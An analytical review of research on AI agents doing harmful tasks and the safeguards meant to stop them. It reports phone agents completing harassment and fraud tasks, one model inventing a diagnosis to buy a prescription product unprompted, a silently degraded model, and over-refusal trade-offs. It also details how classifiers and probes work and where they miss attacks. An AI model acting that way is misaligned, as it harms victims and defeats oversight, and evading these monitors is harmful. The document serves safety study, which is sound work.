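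Sun and colleagues, at Fudan University, tested how often agents refuse tasks that an ordinary phone app allows. They wrote 144 tasks based on six Chinese laws and regulations on the misuse of apps and 34 official or press sources that described violations, and linked each task to the rule it would break. A language model then adapted the tasks to the functions of 27 popular Chinese apps, producing 2,400 candidates. The team kept the 1,381 that were workable and still broke the rule. Harassment and abuse made up 38.1% of the original tasks, and the rest involved false information, unfair competition, social polarisation, fraud and regulated goods.

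The researchers used the 1,381 tasks only for the test that needed the fewest resources. They gave the agent the instruction and a picture of the phone's home screen, then recorded whether its first response was a refusal. For the second test, they used 144 tasks, one for each original case, and recorded a person performing each on a phone. They showed the agent these screens one at a time and compared its choices with the person's. A single mismatch ended the test and counted as a failure, even if the agent had chosen another valid route.

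In the third test, agents attempted 50 of those tasks on a physical phone with live apps. A human had to approve every action before the phone performed it. When an agent tried to take the harmful step, such as tapping "send" on an abusive comment, the researchers blocked it and counted the agent as successful. The instructions were in plain language, with no jailbreak.

| Model | Refused at first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused on recorded screens (144) | Completed on recorded screens (144) | Refused on a phone (50) | Completed on a phone (50) |
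|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 39.6% | 14% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 15.3% | 34.0% | not run | not run |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 38.2% | 6.3% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 20% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | 2.8% | 53.5% | not run | not run |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 29.9% | 0% | 96% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | not run | not run |
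| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% | 78% |

Four of the five agents that ran on a phone completed at least 78% of the tasks. With only 50 tasks, the difference between Gemini's 86% and Seed's 78% could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4's 6% is clearly lower. GPT-5.4 refused 38 tasks, completed three and failed the other nine in some other way. The models at the bottom of the table, which are small enough to run locally and have extra training in operating screens, never refused a task.

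The models that refused at all did so more often when acting on the phone than when tested on only the first step. GPT-5.4's refusal rate rose from 37.9% to 76%, and Gemini's from 4.4% to 14%. Perhaps the harm became clearer once the agent had opened the victim's profile or typed the insult. Even so, the models refused less often on the phone than their own judgement of the tasks would suggest.

Testing on recorded screens partly hides this, probably because the test stops at the first mismatch, before some agents would have refused. Sun and colleagues consider the recordings a good substitute for a phone, since the two tests agreed on whether the agent refused in 89.6% of 250 comparisons. But 100 of those comparisons involve the two models that never refuse under either test, so they agree automatically. Among the other 150, agreement is about 83%. The recordings also greatly underestimate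 how often agents complete tasks, since in 113 cases an agent succeeded on the phone but failed on the recorded screens without refusing.

Because the benchmark defines misuse by law, it includes rules that many countries don't have. The "social polarisation" tasks, 11.6% of the original set, include posts against marriage or having children, and posts that flaunt wealth. Another subcategory covers politically sensitive speech. A provider outside China might well want its model to help with most of these, so some of the failures to refuse are arguably correct. But this can't explain the main result. If the larger set has the same mix, removing the polarisation tasks would raise Gemini's first-step refusal rate only from 4.4% to about 5%, even if Gemini refused none of them.

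### Overt, covert and repeated harm

The models refused mainly when the wording of the task revealed the harm. Sun and colleagues call a task overt if the instruction contains something plainly harmful, such as a threat, an insult or the name of a controlled substance. In a covert task, the agent sends a message, writes a review or posts a phone number, and only the purpose is harmful. Gemini refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks at the first step but only 1.4% of the fraud tasks. Seed refused 11.5% and 2.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of the harassment tasks and 5.9% of the false information tasks. GPT-5.4 was the exception, refusing 41.7% of the fraud tasks as well as 51.3% of the harassment tasks.

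Fraud was also the easiest category for nearly every agent to carry out. GUI-Owl completed 68% of the fraud tasks on the recorded screens and Gemini 52%, because sending a message to a stranger takes only a few taps. Unfair competition tasks, such as mass reporting and fake orders, require working through several menus, and Seed completed only 8.3% of them. These low completion rates are due more to lack of skill than to refusal, so better agents will probably complete more of these tasks unless they also refuse more.

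It is less clear how much a model should refuse. The researchers know that a message offering concert tickets is a scam because they took it from a fraud case, but an honest person with spare tickets might give an agent almost the same instruction. For some covert tasks, helping may be the right policy, considering everyone who could have sent the request. GPT-5.4 may refuse more often because many of the tasks do contain a usable clue, or because it refuses more readily in general. Sun and colleagues did not report how often it refuses harmless tasks while operating a phone, so we can't tell from its 76% rate which explanation is right.

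They also tested harm that comes from repetition, such as mass reporting, and harm that depends on context. For example, "No face detected" is an ordinary technical message, but it becomes an insult when an agent posts it under a real person's livestream. A model has to keep track of what it has already done to detect harm from repetition, and it has to understand what is on the screen to detect harm that depends on context. The test of repetition was fairly weak because two relevant actions counted as success. It shows that agents will begin a bulk task, but not that they can finish thousands of actions before an app detects them.

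The models did not reliably refuse overt requests either. In separate case studies, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to buy combinations of products that could produce a toxic substance or an explosive. None of them refused at any step, and all three pressed the button to pay. One product required a prescription, so Claude, without being told to, invented a diagnosis, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and completed the order. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often models would comply. But they show that GPT-5.4, the most cautious model in the main test, could miss a far more dangerous request, perhaps because it looked like shopping. The prescription case also seems hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the team did not interact with third parties without consent, since a doctor appears to have issued the prescription.

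The researchers performed the 50 tasks themselves, averaging 78 seconds each. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task on a single consumer graphics card. Gemini took 320 seconds and cost about 21 cents. Sun and colleagues conclude that small open-weight agents may already be practical for automated misuse at scale. AutoGLM-Phone's 96% completion on a phone, at 89 seconds per task, reasonably supports this. The evidence for UI-TARS is weaker, because it completed a third of the recorded tasks and never ran on a phone. The researchers based their threshold for "capable" on a single model, Seed, and counted anything up to four times slower than a human as fast enough.

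### Harmful material inside harmless tasks

A model can also overlook harm when it isn't acting as an agent. Chu and colleagues gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate and violence, with instructions for nine innocent tasks, such as translating, polishing or summarising. On average across the models, the translation task produced a harmful response for 51.2% of the texts. The models would probably have refused many of these requests if the task itself had been harmful.

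The models varied widely. Qwen3, an open-weight model, gave harmful responses to an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks for each text, while Llama 3 did so for fewer than 0.2. Newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also often continued with the task. Harmful responses were most common on tasks that relied mostly on the supplied text. Telling the models to check for safety reduced harmful responses substantially, which suggests that many of the models could recognise the harmful material but didn't check for it by default.

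Chu and colleagues compare this with a professional translator, whose code of ethics may require turning down material that endangers the public. But court interpreters, content moderators and researchers who study extremism have to work with such material. A faithful translation of a hateful post is itself hateful, so the scoring can count legitimate work as a failure. Uplift also depends on the task. Someone who already has a dangerous document gains little from a tidier copy, but rather more from a translation into a language they can read or an extension that adds missing detail.

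The measurement has limits. An uncensored model wrote the harmful texts, and OpenAI's automated moderation system selected them and judged most of the responses. Human annotators agreed with the selection in a sample of 400, but automated judges of this kind matched human labels on the responses only about 80% of the time. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but judging errors are less likely to explain the large differences between models and tasks.

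This matters for agents because nearly everything an agent does is a harmless-looking task applied to someone's material. It also means that taps and screenshots can't fully explain what happened on the phones. In both studies the model was given an ordinary task, and the harm came from something other than the requested action.

### Judging a task and doing it

Sun and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize harmful tasks. Using the same system prompt, they asked each model whether each of the 144 tasks from the recorded-screen test was harmful and why. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 96.5% of them, although it had refused only 37.9% of the larger set at the first step. Qwen3.5-Plus identified 93.1% and had refused 2.2%, while GUI-Owl identified 68.8% and had refused none. Human raters scored the explanations for Qwen's and GUI-Owl's correct answers at an average of 4.2 and 3.8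 out of 5, so these two models weren't merely guessing. The researchers call the difference between recognition and refusal a gap between safety awareness and execution.

They had seen something similar while writing the benchmark, when they asked DeepSeek V3.2 to fill in the missing details of 100 violations. It refused 71 times, so they had to write the details by hand. A request to compose harmful text evidently resembled what the model had learned to refuse, but tapping the buttons to publish that text may not have.

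Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. Anyone asked whether a fake restaurant review is harmful will probably say yes, but that doesn't mean a model should refuse every task it would call harmful. The wording in the published prompt, "harmful or non-compliant", sets a lower bar than "bad enough to refuse". The harmless tasks used for comparison came from another benchmark of phone use, so they were probably easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Even so, Seed called 15.3% of them harmful and GPT-5.4 called 9% harmful. A fairer comparison would pair each harmful task with a harmless one that looks nearly the same.

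That objection applies to fake reviews but not to threats or explosives, where a correct judgement ought to lead to a refusal. To explain these cases, Sun and colleagues studied neurons in two open-weight models, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS. They gave the models 1,500 harmful and harmless questions and picked out the neurons that were unusually active on the harmful ones. GUI-Owl had about 4,000 of these "safety neurons". They measured the same neurons while the model judged a harmful task, carried out a harmful task or carried out a harmless one. The neurons were much more active during judging. When the model carried out a harmful task, their activity looked closer to that for a harmless task.

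The researchers infer that the agent task suppresses the model's knowledge of harm. Another explanation is possible, because they didn't test a fourth condition in which the model judged a harmless task. The judging prompt asks about harm and contains the word "harmful", which might excite these neurons whatever the task is. If they were equally active when the model judged a request to set an alarm, the question would explain the result better than suppressed knowledge would. The experiment also covers only two small models, both from the group that never refused, so GPT-5.4's behaviour may have another cause.

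Sun and colleagues suggest two ways training might produce the gap. One is that developers of phone agents often take a safety-trained model and train it further to operate screens, which may weaken its refusals. GUI-Owl, for example, began as a general model called Qwen3-VL-8B. Running the same tasks on the original model would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such comparison. The explanation also fits poorly with Qwen3.5-Plus and Seed, general models that also show the gap.

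The other suggestion is that safety training consists mostly of questions and answers, so the refusals it teaches do not carry over when a model is choosing the next tap. This fits more of the evidence. AgentHarm (2024), a benchmark, found that leading models would carry out malicious multi-step tasks without a jailbreak. The suggestion also fits DeepSeek's refusals. It fits the results of Chu and colleagues too, if the training covered harmful instructions more thoroughly than harmless instructions with harmful material attached. All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which had harmful agent tasks in its safety training.

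### Making the model look before it acts

If the model can recognise harm when asked, the natural remedy is to prompt it to consider harm. The simplest way is to add a safety reminder to the agent's instructions. This raised the refusal rate from 8.3% to 27.8% for Seed and from 2.8% to 14.6% for Qwen3.5-Plus, but had no effect on the three small models.

A stronger version makes the model reflect on its output and withdraw it if the result would be harmful. Seed then refused 95.1% of the harmful tasks, but its score on 116 ordinary phone tasks fell from 71.6% to 67.3%. The time per task rose from roughly three minutes to nearly eight. Qwen3.5-Plus's refusal rate rose to 88.2%, with no loss on ordinary tasks. According to the paper's text, prompting doesn't substantially help small models, but the reported results are more mixed. Reflection raised the refusal rate from zero to 47.9% for GUI-Owl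 and to 28.5% for UI-TARS. Only AutoGLM barely changed, at 4.9%.

Sun and colleagues also tried boosting the safety neurons as the model starts to choose its action. At the lowest setting, GUI-Owl refused 62.5% of the harmful tasks and completed 6.9%, down from 48.6%. Its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 61.2% to 59.7%, and it took about 10% longer. At stronger settings, its refusals levelled off at about 65%. UI-TARS improved by a similar amount at the lowest setting. These results are better evidence than the activity measurements that the neurons influence refusal. They still don't establish that the neurons' low activity caused the original failures, since pushing a model towards "harmful" might make it refuse whatever the initial cause.

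The researchers' preferred remedy is to have a separate model classify each request as harmful or harmless before the agent starts. A very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, caught all 144 harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Wrongly flagging one harmless request in nine would be a serious nuisance in a product where nearly all requests are harmless. The perfect catch rate is also somewhat suspect, because the harmful and harmless tasks came from different sources and the detector may have learned to recognise the style of the benchmark. Because it reads only the request, it would also miss harm that appears later on the screen.

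The ordinary phone tasks used to measure the side effects of these defences have a related problem. They test whether a defence makes the agent worse at everyday jobs, but not whether it makes the agent refuse legitimate requests on sensitive matters, such as a journalist asking for help writing to a victim of harassment.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic publishes a pair of measurements that the phone study lacks, though only for coding. Its Claude Code test has 61 malicious requests, such as building malware or software that monitors someone without consent, and 61 harmless or dual-use ones, such as interpreting the results of an authorised break-in test. The company runs each request ten times, with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off. A separate test asks the model to use a computer for 112 malicious tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and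 abuse at scale. The results below are from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmless and dual-use coding requests completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

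The first two columns show a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing permitted ones. Over the 610 runs of each type, Sonnet 5 refused about 43 more malicious requests than Opus 5 but failed on about 17 more permitted ones. Anthropic had noticed the same trade-off when it compared Sonnet 5 with the older Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but it also refused harmless ones more often. The trade-off is not strict, since Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5 on refusals and completed 99% of the permitted work. The 0.4-point gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on malicious requests is only two or three runs, too few to be meaningful.

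The third column makes the models hard to rank. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious coding requests but the most malicious computer-use tasks, so there seems to be no general tendency to refuse that a single test could measure. Anthropic gives no completion rate for harmless computer-use tasks alongside these results, so Opus 5's 93.8% might reflect either better judgement or more caution.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in the month, shows the same trade-off. Of the models the company evaluated in these agent settings, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Users may therefore find it the most helpful of these models for legitimate security work, and also for harmful work until a classifier intervenes.

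These models refused more in chat, although the tests use different requests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 responded acceptably to 99.67% of 300 single messages that broke the company's election rules, and refused none of 300 harmless ones. In longer adversarial conversations about elections, it responded appropriately 90% of the time, so a persistent user can weaken a refusal even without tools. The 85.7% on computer use might be lower because the model was acting, or because the tasks were harder. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to pose each harmful request both as a question and as a task to carry out.

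Sun and colleagues' results look much worse than Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 21.9% of their tasks at the first step, while all four models in the table refused at least 84% of malicious computer-use tasks. Some of the difference may be real progress, since Sonnet 4.5 is an older model. The tasks are also very different. Anthropic chose requests that violate its usage policy, whereas the phone study includes many covert tasks and some that only Chinese regulators would object to. A company that tests mostly for plain violations will report high refusal rates, but readers can infer little from them about requests like the fake reviews and ordinary-looking scam messages that the phone agents handled so readily.

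The phone study is independent of the American companies, but the models in it are no longer current. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic does not rely on refusals alone for the most dangerous requests. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing defensive or medical work can apply for Mythos. Refusals learned in training are part of the model and apply to both groups of customers, so any safeguard that treats them differently must be outside the model.

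## Classifiers that check requests and outputs while the agent works

Classifiers are separate from the model, so a provider can switch them off for selected customers. The detector in the Fudan phone study checked only the user's instruction, but Anthropic's classifiers also score the model's output as it is generated. This is important for an agent because the harmful step may come an hour after an innocent-looking request.

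### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how to build such a classifier. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wanted to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a list of plain-language rules, which they called a constitution (not the document of the same name that sets out Claude's values). The rules name forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content on nearby subjects, such as high-school chemistry. Without the rules on permitted content, the classifier blocks too much.

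A classifier needs many examples, so the researchers had a language model write them. They used a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers increased the variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known types of jailbreak. They also mixed in ordinary harmless text from contractors.

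They then trained two language models on the labelled examples, one to check requests and the other to check answers. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.03 in its first sentence and 0.6 in its fourth would stop partway through the fourth. The provider chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more harm but also blocks more harmless use.

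In automated tests on new jailbreak attempts, the model alone refused 14%, and the system with classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version with the low false-positive rate, which was not the system tested in those attacks.

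A provider can repeat the process when the rules turn out to be wrong. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, initially blocked almost all questions about biology. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the retrained classifier blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. It now allows most questions about lab results and symptoms but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

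### Probes, and why a cheap check comes first

Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempt to reduce this cost. They first had the classifier judge each answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless without the question. This raised computing costs by 50%. They offset the increase by screening all traffic with a cheaper method and sending only suspicious exchanges to the better classifier.

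The cheapest screen they found was a probe. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns these numbers into a score:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The model has already computed *x* to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

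Probes need careful training, partly because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must score each token as it arrives. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards a useless 50%. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which lets it keep a low score until something harmful appears. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word could not trigger a block.

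In the final system, the probe monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on is blocked. This many false alarms are acceptable because each one triggers a second check instead of immediately blocking the answer.

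The table compares four versions. A "serious breach" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the test's eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
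| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and hard to dispute. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row represents a single breach in about 198,000 attempts. The rate in the row above would give an average of 1.7 breaches in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be luck.

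The paper also contrasts its 0.05% block rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But its own version of the older design blocked only 0.073%, so most of the reduction must have come from something other than probes, perhaps a different threshold or better training data. The final system blocks slightly more than the two before it. All these rates include correct blocks as well as false positives, and they cover only weapons, which few users ask about.

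### Google's probes for hacking requests

Harmful requests are harder to detect in computer security because they resemble ordinary programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its public Gemini products. The study covers only what users send, not the model's replies.

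Long prompts caused the most trouble, which matters for agents because an agent may load a whole codebase before it does anything. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts, because one harmful request among a million tokens of harmless code barely changes the average. One probe that used the highest scores in the prompt instead caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the final design averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

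They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to act as a classifier:

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
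| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Neither is good enough to use alone. The probe would block about one ordinary coding request in 140 (0.7%). It also missed a quarter of the conversations that began innocently and turned malicious, which is how a patient attacker would probably use an agent.

Kramár and colleagues got better results by combining the probe with Gemini. The system relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low, and sent only the cases in between to Gemini. One such arrangement made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That result depends on how errors are weighted. The researchers treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. The uncertainty ranges also overlap for most of the systems they compared.

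Fable 5's security safeguards have the same two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, where it expects the most widespread abuse. It tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, which gives an agent up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known browser flaw. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average.

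That is a very high catch rate, though the agent did a fair amount of work before the flag. That work may have been mostly preparation, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked its answers. Nobody in those evaluations was trying to evade the safeguards.

### Four categories of cyber use

A classifier for computer security has to separate tasks that use the same skills. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension in June 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish:

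| Category | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Always block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network to test its defences | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning a public website to see what software it runs | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
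| Benign | Fixing a flaw that somebody has already identified | Allow |

The line between the first two categories depends on who benefits. Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers much more than defenders, although it concedes that defenders regularly do some of them, such as testing whether a program can evade antivirus software. High-risk tasks are part of a security professional's normal work. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful use differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request, so it has to treat security professionals and attackers the same way.

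Finding software flaws falls into more than one category. Anthropic wants to block it only when Fable 5 could find a flaw that other widely available models can't. The same request can move from high to low risk when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier also has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Comparing Fable 5 with other models is a sensible way to define uplift, but it must be very hard to turn into training examples.

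The published categories may not match what users experience. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classes malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) as benign use. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, warns that classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis" on its generally available models and directs professionals to apply for looser restrictions. Either Anthropic has changed what it counts as benign since the summer, or the classifiers interrupt work that it still considers harmless.

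These categories exclude web scraping, solving CAPTCHAs, and fraud that doesn't involve malware. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Stopping the dating-app operation described earlier would therefore have required safeguards other than the cyber classifiers.

OpenAI also checks in two stages, at least for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast model first determines only whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get something harmful. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a purpose, so OpenAI's first stage should be simpler to build, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as homework about cells, to the second check.

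This comparison covers design but not performance, because Cunningham and colleagues give no error rates for OpenAI's system. Understanding AI's review *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published during Fable 5's launch week, says Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

### How layers combine

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", meaning that a harmful request has to get past several imperfect safeguards in turn. A second safeguard adds less protection the more it fails on the same requests as the first.

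Suppose the model's own refusals miss 20% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 20% × 5% = 1% of harmful requests get past both. But the requests that the model fails to refuse may also be unusually hard for the classifier to catch. If the classifier misses a quarter of them, 20% × 25% = 5% of harmful requests get past both.

The two examples can't describe the same set of requests, because a classifier that lets through 10% of all harmful requests can't also have a 5% miss rate on them. The 5% in the second example must come from an easier test. This could easily happen if a company measures its classifier on plainly harmful requests, most of which the model would have refused anyway. The useful figure is the classifier's miss rate on requests that the model fails to refuse.

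In tests by Sharma and colleagues, 86% of jailbreak attempts got past the model without classifiers, and fewer than 5% did with them. By a rough estimate, the classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts the model failed to refuse. That is encouraging, but the attempts were machine-generated, and a person who studies a particular classifier may do better.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked so well together. They didn't test whether the probe tends to fail in the same cases where the model fails to refuse. It might, because the probe reads the same activations that produce the refusal.

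The phone study's neuron measurements suggested that signs of harm are fainter inside a model when it acts than when it chats. If so, a probe trained only on chat might miss the harmful tasks that an agent fails to refuse. The obvious remedy is to train probes on agent tasks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and the ExploitBench result suggests that this can work.

Adding a safeguard also blocks more harmless requests if it can block requests on its own. If refusals wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests and a classifier wrongly stops 1%, together they stop almost 3%. Requiring a second stage to confirm what the first stage flags reduces false positives, but harmful requests that the first stage misses never reach the second. Providers therefore set the first stage to flag generously.

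Classifiers that work during a conversation also have to be fast. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that classifiers that examine conversations afterwards can perform better because they have more time and computing power. They run too late to stop the first harmful answer, but they can reveal that somebody has found a way around the safeguards.

### Visible and silent fallback

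When a classifier flags a request, the system can stop or pass the request to a less capable model. At launch, Fable 5's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The API instead blocked the request and returned a reason, unless the developer had chosen automatic fallback. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no fallback.

Falling back to a weaker model limits what a user can do in a sensitive field, while still giving people with harmless work a competent answer. Anthropic reports that in a test on Firefox flaws, run without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. But an attacker also gets any help that Opus 4.8 can give and does not refuse, so fallback is only as safe as the weaker model and its safeguards.

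Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording from the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would keep answering such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective through methods that included altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations and adding a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

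Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release on 9 June, and many were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

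*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for using a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

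Secrecy has some merit, because an attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can keep changing the request until it succeeds. A hidden restriction gives them much less information. But honest users lose the same information, so they don't know to rephrase the request, switch to another model or complain. Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claim of very few false positives difficult to check, since the people affected had no way to report them.

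Silent weakening is probably worse in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot's user can see a poor answer and judge it, but an agent builds on its earlier steps. If it deliberately writes a slightly worse training program on the third step, the user may spend days looking for a fault in their own data. Visible fallback also changes the agent's abilities halfway through a job, but the user knows which steps to check.

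Some of the anger was about the restriction itself. Building a rival model breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but it isn't clearly misuse. Anthropic said it was concerned that this might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the fallback visible doesn't answer this objection, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Goldman that the new arrangement might mistakenly flag more harmless requests while the company refined its classifiers.

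## Choosing how much harmless use to block

Every classifier needs a threshold, and whoever sets it decides how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for each harmful one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it knew were too broad. Three days later a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model, and when Fable 5 returned, it blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

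### A rule for when to block

The cost-benefit comparison behind refusals also gives a threshold for classifiers. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that answering it would add, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The threshold for blocking depends on the harm done by allowing a harmful request (*H*) and the harm done by blocking a harmless one (*B*). If the two are equal, the provider should block a request when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, the provider should block when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should then block a type of request even if 998 out of every 1,000 people who send it are honest.

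Falling back to a weaker model changes both how much honest users lose and how much harm blocking prevents. Suppose the weaker model is 80% as useful to an honest user and gives an attacker 10% as much help. Blocking then loses the honest user only 0.2*B* and prevents 0.9*H* of harm. With *H* still 1,000 times *B*, the threshold drops to about 0.02%, so a provider with a good fallback can justify blocking more. But if the weaker model would help the attacker just as much, blocking prevents nothing and no value of *p* justifies it. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether this was true.

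One gap in the rule is that nobody knows *H*. Suppose a certain kind of answer has a 99% chance of causing 100 times *B* in harm and a 1% chance of causing a million times *B*. The expected harm is about 10,100 times *B*, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case, for which there is the least evidence. Two careful people who judge that case differently can therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

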